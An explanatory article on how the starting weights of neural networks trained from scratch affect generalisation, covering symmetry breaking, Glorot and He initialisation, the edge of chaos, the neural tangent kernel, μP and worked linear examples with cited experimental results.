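# How Weight Initialisation Affects the Generalisation of Neural Networks Trained from Scratch

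## What is weight initialisation, and what does it mean to say that it affects generalisation?

Weight initialisation gives every adjustable number in a neural network a value before training begins, usually using a random number generator. Training then changes these values thousands of times, and the effect of the starting values often disappears. But two networks that differ only in their starting weights can both fit the same training examples perfectly and still perform differently on new ones.

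### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units arranged in layers. Numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers, and leave at the output layer as a prediction. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and its own constant, the bias, and then puts the sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

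Even small networks have a lot of weights, and each weight needs a starting value. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a network with 26 inputs, five hidden layers of 11 units and two outputs. Connecting every unit to every unit in the next layer takes 792 weights.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. Networks that sort things into classes usually use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight the other way:

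new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the training examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A full pass through the data is called an epoch. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

The formula uses an old weight, but none exists at the first step, so whoever trains the network has to supply one. One option is to copy the weights of a network already trained on other data. Training from scratch means starting with weights that don't come from such earlier training.

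Generalisation is how well a trained network does on examples it was not trained on. Researchers measure it on test data, which they keep out of training.

### Why the training data do not settle the weights

Many different settings of the weights fit the same data, and some of them compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, does not change the function. With ReLU, neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten.

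Different settings of a network's weights can give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs on other inputs, just as many curves can pass through the same few points. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes and 10,000 more for testing. Earlier work found that popular image classifiers can memorise the whole training set even when every label is replaced with a random one. A network with that much capacity could also learn all the correct training labels and still be badly wrong about other images.

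Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately produced such networks by training ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD from two kinds of starting weights. One kind was the usual random initialisation. The other came from first training the network to memorise random labels. After training on the correct labels, both versions reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy was 84.8% from the random initialisation and 56.0% from the weights that had memorised random labels.

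Training from the sabotaged start is not training from scratch, because the weights had already learned something, even if it was nonsense. Liu and colleagues also note that ordinary random starts tend to generalise about equally well, and in their experiments common training aids such as weight decay removed nearly all of the gap between the sabotaged and random starts. The result therefore shows that networks that fit the training data perfectly can still generalise very differently depending on their starting weights, but not that everyday choices of starting weights matter much.

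Inductive bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some functions and not at others that fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture, the learning rate, and the weight decay all contribute to it. The starting weights also contribute, because gradient descent takes small downhill steps, and the solutions it can reach depend on where it starts.

### Why equal starting weights fail

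Giving every weight the same value would be the simplest way to begin. It fails, and a very small network is enough to see why. Take one input x, two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights w₁ and w₂, and one output that combines them with weights v₁ and v₂:

output = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

Let the input be 1, the correct output 1, the loss half the squared error, and all four weights 0.5. The output is 0.5, which is too low by 0.5. The slope of the loss for w₁ is the error times v₁ times x, or −0.25. The slope for w₂ is also −0.25, because every number in the calculation is the same, and so are the slopes for the two outgoing weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, all four weights move to 0.525. The two hidden units are still identical after this step, so they receive equal updates at every later step too, and training never separates them.

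Now start with w₁ at 0.6 and w₂ at 0.4. The output is still 0.5, but the slopes for the outgoing weights come to −0.30 and −0.20, so v₁ moves to 0.53 and v₂ to 0.52. From the second step on, the two hidden units receive different corrections and can take on different jobs. Researchers call this symmetry breaking. (Starting every weight at zero is worse still in this example: all four slopes are zero and nothing moves.)

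The same reasoning holds at any width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that a hidden layer whose units all start alike behaves as if it had a single unit, and that drawing each weight independently at random is perhaps the simplest cure. The chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* includes a numerical check on a layer of 16 units. The largest difference between the slopes of any two units was 0.00 with constant weights and 0.16 with random weights of the same typical size.

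Randomness elsewhere in training can sometimes make identical units differ, even without random initialisation. Random batches don't help, since both copies of a unit receive the same batch. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, does separate them, as an earlier edition, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), points out. Even tiny irregularities in hardware arithmetic can be enough. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) describes experiments in which only this hardware noise could make a network's identical units differ. It worked in some runs, but in several others the units separated too slowly for the network to recover fully within 200 epochs.

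### Scale, structure and draw

Random starting weights still leave a good deal to choose, and much confusion about initialisation comes from lumping the choices together.

The starting scale is the typical size of the weights, usually measured by the standard deviation of the distribution they are drawn from. Structure is how the weights relate to one another, meaning whether they are independent or correlated and how their total size is divided among the layers. Two networks can have the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) even if most of it is in the first layer of one and the last layer of the other. The constant weights in the 16-unit check failed only because of their structure, since they were as large as the random weights that worked.

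Initialisation also involves the draw, the particular set of numbers that the random number generator produces for a given scale and structure. A seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, determines the draw. In many programs the same seed also determines the order of the training data, so a paper that compares "different seeds" may have changed the starting weights, the data order, or both.

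The distinction matters in practice because scale and structure are design decisions. Someone who finds a better scale can make it part of the training procedure and keep using it, but a lucky draw is much harder to turn into a rule.

Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They use "learning opacity" to mean that researchers can inspect every weight at every step of training and still not understand why training goes as it does. They trace this to three features that neural networks share with complex systems in nature, such as the weather: sensitivity to weight initialisation, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback between individual weight updates and the slope of the loss.

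They argue that the exact initial weights matter less than the initialisation strategy, meaning the choice of distribution and its parameters. Their evidence comes from well-known older experiments. In one, a network trained successfully from one bell-shaped distribution but failed to train from another that differed in a single parameter. In another, changing the parameters of a uniform distribution shifted the test error by up to about 12 percentage points. They consider this a source of opacity because even experts can rarely predict what a given strategy will do before training, so choosing one often means guessing.

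Stein and Raidl's ranking of strategy above exact values looks right if accuracy on ordinary test data is what counts, but it is less safe for anything that depends on which solution training reaches. The exact values can decide which network comes out of training while barely affecting its accuracy. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers with all other randomness identical, and found that changing a single starting weight was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows. The original network finished with 90.0% test accuracy and the altered one with 90.12%.

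### What the starting weights can affect

"Affects the result" can mean several things too. The most basic is whether training works at all. The *Numerical Stability* chapter in Dive into Deep Learning describes a network with ten hidden layers of 256 units, trained to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. With a starting scale of 0.01, the signals shrank as they passed through the layers. After ten epochs the loss had not changed, and accuracy was 10%, the level of random guessing. With a starting scale of 1, the signals grew too large, and a single update changed the weights so much that the next calculation overflowed. Standard initialisation schemes avoid both failures by matching the scale to the width of each layer.

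A network stuck at 10% accuracy does as badly on the training data as on the test data, so its test score is no evidence about generalisation.

When training does work, researchers usually measure generalisation by accuracy on in-distribution test data, which come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data, as when a classifier trained on daytime street photographs is used at night. Two such networks could agree on nearly every daytime picture but disagree at night, because nothing in the training photographs, or in a daytime test set, favours one night-time behaviour over the other. An experiment that finds no effect of the starting weights on in-distribution accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether they affect out-of-distribution accuracy.

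### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a researcher trains one network from small starting weights and another from large ones, and the first scores two points higher on test data. The small starting weights may have led to better generalisation, or the second network may not have finished learning.

Both networks have to fit the training data equally well, or a difference in their test accuracy could simply reflect how well each one trained. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a large study of what predicts generalisation, stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, the remaining training loss would itself have predicted which networks generalised well. Even the tiny differences in loss left by the stopping rule could correlate with generalisation. Every network in the study had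 a training accuracy above 99%, yet the gap between training and test performance varied widely. Fitting the training data perfectly or almost perfectly is called interpolation. It is the clearest setting for studying how initialisation affects generalisation, because any difference in test accuracy must then come from something other than the fit. The 12-point difference in test error that Stein and Raidl cite does not establish such an effect by itself, because test error alone doesn't show how well each network fitted its training data.

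Everything else about the two runs has to match as well. To isolate each source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, Summers and Dinneen gave each its own seed. They then varied one seed over 100 training runs while holding the others constant, and measured how much the results spread. An experimenter comparing scales can control the other sources of randomness in the same way, and can also use the same random numbers for both networks' starting weights, multiplied by a different constant in each.

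Comparing initialisation schemes also requires several runs of each, with different seeds. In Summers and Dinneen's image experiments, changing only the seed for the starting weights produced test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, so a 0.2-point difference between single runs of two schemes may be due to chance. The difference between schemes has to be distinguishable from the variation between runs of the same scheme.

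When an experiment varies only the initialisation, its result applies only to the training recipe that was held fixed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) found that generalisation depended on the starting scale under SGD with a low learning rate. Under well-tuned SGD with weight decay, or under Adam (a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight), the networks generalised about equally well from every scale tested.

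## Do the standard initialisation schemes improve generalisation, or only make training possible?

Glorot and He initialisation, two widely used schemes, set the scale of the initial weights so that signals neither fade nor blow up as they pass through the network. Their derivations don't involve test data, and in the experiments that introduced them, they mostly made training faster or made it possible at all. However, later work on very deep networks found initial scales at which a network fits its training data perfectly but does no better than guessing on new images.

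### How each layer changes the variance

Take one unit with n incoming connections and a bias of zero. Before the activation function, its value is y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, and independent of the inputs. Each product then has mean zero and variance Var(w) · E[x²], where E[x²] is the average square of an input. There are n such products and their variances add up:

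Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

The inputs x come from the previous layer. With an activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that barely changes small numbers, E[x²] is about equal to the variance of y in that layer. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n · Var(w), so the variance stays the same only if this factor is 1. Over 30 layers, a factor of 0.5 reduces the variance to about a billionth of its original value, and a factor of 1.5 increases it about 192,000 times.

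Keeping the factor at 1 on the way forward takes Var(w) = 1/n_in, where n_in is the number of units feeding into the layer. But training also sends slopes backwards through the same weights, and there each unit adds up contributions from its n_out outgoing connections, so the backward signal needs Var(w) = 1/n_out. Both conditions hold only if the layers are equally wide. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise:

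Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

The weights in a layer that goes from 300 units to 100 get a variance of 0.005. This multiplies the signal's variance by 1.5 in the forward pass and the gradient's variance by 0.5 in the backward pass, which does little harm in a single layer.

ReLU changes the sum, because it turns the negative half of the values into zeros and so halves E[x²]. The factor per layer becomes ½ · n_in · Var(w). He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore doubled the variance:

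Var(w) = 2/n_in

A ReLU network that starts with a weight variance of 1/n_in instead has a factor of 0.5, which is the vanishing case in the example. He and colleagues also showed that n_out works about as well as n_in, because the mismatches between neighbouring layers mostly cancel across the network.

### What the original experiments measured

Glorot and Bengio compared their scheme with the common rule of the time, which drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. That rule gives a variance of 1/(3n), so the signal loses about two thirds of its variance at every layer. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four image tasks and picked the best learning rate separately for each. The tanh networks had these test errors:

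| Task | Old rule | Glorot initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Shapeset (generated shapes) | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 52.92% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 70.58% | 68.57% |

Although all eight of these networks trained, the largest gap in the table, on Shapeset, mostly reflects how far training got rather than better generalisation. Shapeset is a program that generates new pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses throughout training, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. Glorot and Bengio also read the result this way, writing that the old rule converged more slowly and apparently ended in poorer minima.

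The other three tasks had fixed training sets, but the comparison gives only test errors, so the gaps of 0.1 to 3 points could come from a better fit to the training data or from better generalisation. The gaps also depended on the activation function. With softsign, which saturates more gradually than tanh, the new scheme raised the MNIST error from 1.64% to 1.72%.

One network in the study, which used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, nearly failed to train. Its error was 82.61% on Shapeset's nine classes. Early in training, the outputs of its top hidden layer got stuck near zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat and very little gradient passes back through it.

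He and colleagues compared their initialisation scheme with Glorot's on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In a 14-layer ReLU network, the error was 33.82% with their scheme and 33.90% with Glorot's, and they saw no clear advantage in accuracy for either. A 22-layer network trained with both schemes, though the error began to fall earlier with theirs. A 30-layer network trained with their scheme but stalled completely with Glorot's.

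That 30-layer network is the best-known success of He initialisation, but its error was 38.56%, clearly higher than the 14-layer network's. The scheme made the deeper network trainable, but the extra depth didn't help on this task. In this study, the two schemes gave almost the same accuracy when both could train the network, so the choice between them mattered mainly when one failed.

### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

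Keeping the variance steady is not enough if two different images turn into the same signal on the way. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, followed pairs of inputs through very wide random networks with weight variance σ_w²/n and some variance in the biases. In such a network the variance of a single signal soon settles at a fixed value, q*. The fate of a pair depends on

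χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a standard normal random number. Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by χ₁.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the distance shrinks until, at sufficient depth, every input gives the same output. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where the signals from even two nearly identical images drift apart until they are almost unrelated. Backpropagated gradients follow the same factor, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is called the edge of chaos, and He initialisation puts a ReLU network on it.

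Away from the boundary, information about how two inputs relate fades over a characteristic number of layers, ξ. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ₁, so χ₁ = 0.9 gives about 9.5 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they could train up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, which would be 57 layers in this example. At the edge of chaos ξ is infinite and the limit disappears. (Dropout brings it back: switching off even 1% of the units capped the trainable depth at about 100 layers.)

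They stressed that they were studying trainability, not test accuracy. When training succeeded, the networks fitted their training data perfectly and reached test accuracies of about 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. Bukva and de Gier (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, examined how strongly tanh units saturate at different points along the boundary and concluded that starting on the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

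### Networks that train perfectly and fail to generalise

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked what happens on test data in each phase. Their tool was the neural tangent kernel, a table of scores for pairs of inputs. The score for two images measures how much a small training step on one of them changes the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network of the kind they studied, the scores stay fixed throughout training (this is the lazy regime), which makes the final prediction a matter of algebra:

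prediction = Θ(new, training) · Θ(training, training)⁻¹ · training labels

Here Θ holds the scores. The eigenvalues of the table for the training images determine how fast the network learns different patterns in the labels. The slowest pattern takes about κ times as long to learn as the fastest, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

A made-up case with two training images shows the conflict. Image A has the label +1, image B has −1, and a new image C looks more like A.

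- In a chaotic network, each image might score 100 with itself, A and B score 1 with each other, and C scores 2 with A and 1 with B. Then κ is 1.02, so training is quick, but the prediction for C is only (2 − 1)/99, or about 0.01.
- In an ordered network, each image might again score 100 with itself, while A and B score 99 with each other, and C scores 99.8 with A and 99.2 with B. The prediction for C is now a useful 0.6, but κ is 199 and training is very slow.

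Depth makes both problems worse. In the chaotic phase, predictions for new inputs shrink to zero exponentially as layers are added, and the network comes to act like a hash function, giving similar inputs unrelated outputs. In the ordered phase, κ grows exponentially with depth, so the network can't be trained, although it could generalise if it were. At the edge of chaos, κ levels off and predictions shrink only in proportion to 1/depth.

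Xiao and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks, the standard type for images, using 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 400 combinations of weight variance and depth. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy but only around 10% test accuracy, which is no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy dropped with depth, but the networks that did train generalised better.

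Schoenholz and colleagues had found very deep chaotic networks hard to train. The learning rate probably explains why the results differ. Xiao and colleagues set it from the largest eigenvalue for each network, which in the chaotic phase means shrinking it exponentially with depth to match the exploding gradients.

The experiment shows that the starting scale can ruin generalisation without harming the fit to the training data. The failures came from deep networks far inside the chaotic phase, so they don't show that carefully adjusting the scale near the boundary of that phase improves generalisation much.

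The explanation is also less certain than the experimental result. Xiao and colleagues note that the kernel often fails to describe real networks, for instance because they are too narrow or use a large learning rate. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the scores change substantially during training in deep chaotic networks, so the fixed-kernel theory holds there only if the network is shallow relative to its width.

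### The boundary in networks of finite width

Real layers have a limited number of units, so their random weights don't average out completely. In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved that a variance of 2/n_in keeps the average squared size of the signal constant in ReLU networks of any width. They also found that, even with this variance, the signal's size can fluctuate widely from layer to layer in a plain network. These fluctuations grow exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers, so deep networks need to be wider to avoid them.

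Their experiments tested whether training gets started, by counting the epochs a network needed to reach 20% test accuracy on MNIST, about twice the accuracy of random guessing. With width equal to depth and the right variance for the initial weights, a 100-layer network needed fewer epochs than a 10-layer one.

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated how finite width shifts the boundary. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal odds. The average over many networks stays constant, but in a typical network the two factors occur about equally often, and because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, the distance slowly shrinks. To preserve distances in a typical network, the weights must start slightly larger. For tanh networks of width N with a bias variance of 0.05, the boundary moves up by about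 8/N in σ_w².

The shift matters for the slopes. In a network of width 64, the median squared slope 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output on the old boundary, and 0.83 on the corrected one. Caesar built the correction into a starting rule called Crinit and trained 100 tanh networks per rule and depth on MNIST, for two epochs each. The networks had a width of 64 and no normalisation layers or skip connections, the aids that usually keep signals stable in deep networks. Mean test accuracies were:

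| Starting rule | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1/(3n), labelled PyTorch | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Variance 1/n (equal to Glorot's here) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Variance 2/n (He) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |

The large gaps at 96 layers arise mostly because some networks failed to train. Only 10 of the 100 networks with variance 1/n reached 85% training accuracy, against 91 with Crinit. At 32 layers, the rules that made training possible gave final results within 1.3 points of each other. Even that gap may reflect training speed, since the runs lasted only two epochs and Crinit reached 85% training accuracy in 159 steps, compared with 257 for variance 1/n.

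The finite-width correction made no measurable difference to final accuracy at either depth. Most of Crinit's advantage came from how it chooses a point along the boundary and how it scales the first layer.

### Setting the scale in very wide networks

Glorot and He initialisation control the size of the signal before training starts, but in a very wide network the first training step can undo that control. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates this with a network of one input, n hidden units with no activation function, and one output. The input weights U have variance 1 and the output weights V have variance 1/n, so the output starts at a sensible size. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds a term θ · UᵀU to the factor that multiplies the input, where θ is an ordinary-sized number that depends on the error. UᵀU is the sum of n squares and comes to about n, so with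 1,000 hidden units the output changes by about 1,000θ times the input.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, prevents this by setting the starting scale and the learning rate of each layer together. In the example, μP starts the output weights with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n, divides their learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of the input weights by n. Every term in the updated output then stays about the same size at any width. In larger networks, the hidden layers keep the usual starting variance of 1/n_in, and the output layer gets 1/n_in².

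The main benefit of μP is that engineers can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. With standard scaling, the best learning rate for a small CIFAR-10 network shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units, but with μP it stayed the same. *Tensor Programs V* describes tuning a model with 40 million parameters and copying its settings to a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, although the two runs also differed in their attention mechanism and numerical precision.

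The method has limits even for hyperparameter transfer, its intended purpose. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a general proof as an open question. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transferred hyperparameters work mainly early in training, unless weight decay is also adjusted.

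This work treats initialisation mainly as a matter of stable training. That view suits large models with plentiful data. In *Tensor Programs V*, which focuses on training loss, test loss also improved because overfitting was not the bottleneck. But besides stabilising training, μP was designed to keep very wide networks learning new features instead of falling into the lazy regime, as *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) explains.

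The case is weaker for small data sets, where a network can fit every example and still generalise badly. *Tensor Programs V* warns that copying settings may not be enough when fine-tuning on small data sets, and that the right amount of weight decay or dropout depends on the size of both the data set and the model.

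## Why can the starting weights still be visible in a network that fits its training data perfectly?

Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the network's outputs on the training examples. With more weights than examples, some directions have no effect on those outputs, so training leaves the part of the starting weights along those directions unchanged. This is exactly true for linear regression. Several studies extend the argument to neural networks, where it holds only approximately.

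### Gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

Linear regression is a network without hidden layers. It has d weights and predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Suppose there are n training examples, where n < d, and no input is a linear combination of the others. Let X be the table with one input per row, and let y be the list of correct outputs. The weights fit the data perfectly when Xw = y. These are n equations in d unknowns, so infinitely many settings of the weights satisfy them.

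If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for one example is (w·x − y)x, the error times the input. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. However long training runs, the total change from the start w₀ is a weighted sum of training inputs, with no component perpendicular to all of them. Only one perfect fit meets that condition:

w_final = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

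Here X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which gives the smallest weight change that produces the required output changes, so w_final is the perfect fit nearest to w₀. Any other perfect fit differs from w_final by a vector perpendicular to every training input and so, by Pythagoras, lies farther from w₀. SGD ends at the same point if it converges, because its steps are also sums of training inputs. Adam generally ends elsewhere because it rescales each weight's slope separately.

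The simplest case has two weights and one training example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1. If the weights start at (0, b), the slope of the loss is w₁ − 1 for the first weight and always zero for the second, because the second weight's input is zero. Training therefore ends at (1, b), with no training error for any value of b. If the true weights are (1, 0), the network's error on a new input is b·x₂, and its mean square is b² when x₂ has mean zero and variance 1. The test error is therefore 9 when b = 3 and 0.01 when b = 0.1.

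The directions that training leaves unchanged can involve several weights at once. With the example x = (1, 1), y = 2 and starting weights of (3, 1), the prediction is too high by 2, and training lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach (2, 0). Both weights have changed, but the difference between them is still 2.

Starting from zero gives the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies this well-known result to networks trained to reproduce their own input. A one-layer linear network of this kind, started at zero, turns every new image into a combination of the training images. But if its starting weights already copy the input to the output, the training error is zero from the beginning, so training changes nothing and the network reproduces every new image perfectly. Zero is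 therefore a sensible default, but not the best start for every task. How well the network generalises depends on how close its starting weights are to the true rule in the directions that the training data don't constrain.

### How much error a random start adds

For n examples without noise, the final weights match the true rule in n directions and keep their starting values in the other d − n. Assume that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The test error is then the squared distance between the final weights and the true ones. If each starting weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ², it adds σ² on average in each untouched direction:

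expected test error = error from a zero start + σ²(d − n)

With 1,000 weights and 200 examples, a starting scale σ of 0.1 adds 8 to the squared error, and 0.01 adds 0.08. The standard starting variance of 1/n_in, here 1/1,000, adds 0.8. That network's random outputs have a variance of 1 before training, so fitting the 200 examples removes only a fifth of that variance.

Surviving starting weights harm predictions only where new inputs vary in ways the training inputs did not. Assuming isotropic inputs can therefore overstate the harm. If x₂ in the two-weight example had a variance of 0.01, the test error would be 0.01b². Similarly, training does not change the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training picture, but this does no harm as long as the pixel is also black in the test pictures.

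Weight decay gradually removes the part of the starting weights that fitting the data leaves unchanged. In directions where the data produce no gradient, each step only multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. After t steps, about e^(−ηλt) of the weight is left. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it halves about every 13,900 steps, or roughly 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images. After 60,000 steps, 5% is left, and the squared error it causes has fallen to 0.25% of its original value. Decay also shifts the fitted weights slightly. In the two-weight example, the first weight settles at 1/(1 + λ), or 0.9995, instead of 1. This decay is one plausible reason why *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* found little effect of the starting scale under well-tuned SGD with weight decay.

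However, a network can fit its training data long before the decay is complete. Stopping training as soon as the training error reaches zero would keep most of the starting weights' contribution.

### Noisy data and early stopping

Real labels contain errors, and a network that trains for long enough will fit those too. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out how this interacts with the starting weights. In their model, a linear "teacher" with random weights labels random inputs and adds noise, and a linear "student" learns from the labelled examples. They followed the student's error separately along each direction in the space of inputs. Let s measure how much the training inputs vary along a direction, T be the variance of the teacher's weights, V the variance of the noise, and τ a constant that sets the speed of learning.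 The direction's contribution to the test error at time t is

(T + σ²) · e^(−2st/τ) + (V/s) · (1 − e^(−st/τ))²

The term containing T + σ² is the gap between the student's starting weights and the teacher's, which closes during training. The term containing V is the noise the student has fitted, which grows. Neither term changes in directions where s is zero, which Advani and Saxe call the frozen subspace. In directions where s is small but positive, the student learns slowly, and dividing by s magnifies the noise it eventually fits.

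It can therefore help to stop training before the student fits the noise. But early stopping also leaves the weights closer to where they started, so it works well only if the starting weights are small. Advani and Saxe derived approximate test errors for data with little noise and a well-chosen amount of regularisation, which they used to stand in for early stopping. With α for the number of examples per weight, a teacher variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the approximations give:

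| Examples per weight (α) | Approximate test error | Zero start | Starting variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (T + σ²)(1 − α) + V | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 1 | √((T + σ²)V) + V | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Vα/(α − 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With half as many examples as weights, starting with large weights roughly doubles the error. The increase, σ²(1 − α), is the earlier σ²(d − n) divided by d, because the inputs here have variance 1/d. With twice as many examples as weights, the starting weights no longer affect the error.

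Simulated linear students with 300 weights matched the theory closely over 20 trials, but their weights started at zero, so the simulations did not test the σ² term. Advani and Saxe also trained ReLU students with one hidden layer of up to 16,326 units on 300 noisy examples. The largest network had the lowest test error when they stopped training at the best moment. The trained weights in these runs also started at or near zero, so the results support the account of noise and network size, but the advice to start small in nonlinear networks rests on analogy with the linear case. Advani and Saxe warn that the linear analysis holds only approximately for nonlinear networks. For instance, with as many weights as examples, the linear theory predicts a test error that grows without limit, but the error seemed to level off in a ReLU network with both layers trained.

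Depth can amplify the starting weights even without activation functions. In the deep linear networks analysed by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), the first layer's weights stay frozen in directions absent from the training data, but the later layers still change and multiply them. Suppose a network with output v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) is trained on the single example x = (1, 0), y = 1, with all three weights starting at 0.1. With small steps, v and w₁ both grow to 1 while w₂ stays at 0.1. The output's unwanted dependence on x₂ is v·w₂, which rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Smaller starting weights leave a smaller error but slow training, because the gradients in a deep network are tiny when all its weights are. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky suggest that this trade-off may explain why some initialisations train quickly and generalise poorly.

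### The output of an untrained network

The same argument carries over to nonlinear networks that stay in the lazy regime. If the weights θ move only slightly from their start θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + (slopes of the output at θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear regression again, with the slopes as the inputs and an extra term, the output of the untrained network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved that training such a linearised network ends at the perfect fit nearest to θ₀, and worked out what happens to the untrained output:

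final output = fit to the labels from a zero output + initial output − fit to the initial output

The last term is what the network would learn, starting from a zero output, if its labels were the initial outputs at the training points. Suppose the untrained network outputs 0.7 for some new input, and this fit predicts 0.5 there. Training then removes 0.5 of the initial output, and the remaining 0.2 stays in the prediction. If random initial outputs average to zero, the expected test error is the error of a network that starts from a zero output plus the average square of this leftover. More training data shrinks the leftover because the fit then matches the initial output at more points.

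Making all the weights tiny would bring the initial output close to zero, but it would also slow training and take the network out of the lazy regime. Zhang and colleagues instead proposed antisymmetric initialisation, which changes the structure of the starting weights and leaves their scale alone. It uses two copies of the network with identical starting weights, and subtracts one copy's output from the other's:

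output = (f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′)) / √2, with θ′ = θ at the start

The difference is exactly zero for every input at first. The copies then separate because their slopes have opposite signs. Dividing by √2 keeps the neural tangent kernel the same as for a single copy, so in the lazy regime the trick removes the leftover and changes nothing else. An older trick, which duplicates only the last hidden layer with opposite output weights, also gives a zero output but changes the kernel. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) describes antisymmetric initialisation as a simple way to control how the initial output biases the solution.

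Zhang and colleagues tested this on three problems:

- **A sine curve.** A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units learned sin(4x) from ten points, with a starting scale ten times Glorot's. Its final curve fluctuated between the points, as the formula predicted, while the antisymmetric version was much flatter.
- **Boston house prices.** A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units trained on 400 homes, with five times Glorot's scale. The formula predicted its outputs on the 106 test homes well, and antisymmetric initialisation gave a much smaller test error.
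- **MNIST digits.** A network with four hidden layers of 400 units trained with cross-entropy and Adam. With antisymmetric initialisation it passed 90% accuracy on both training and test data after one epoch.

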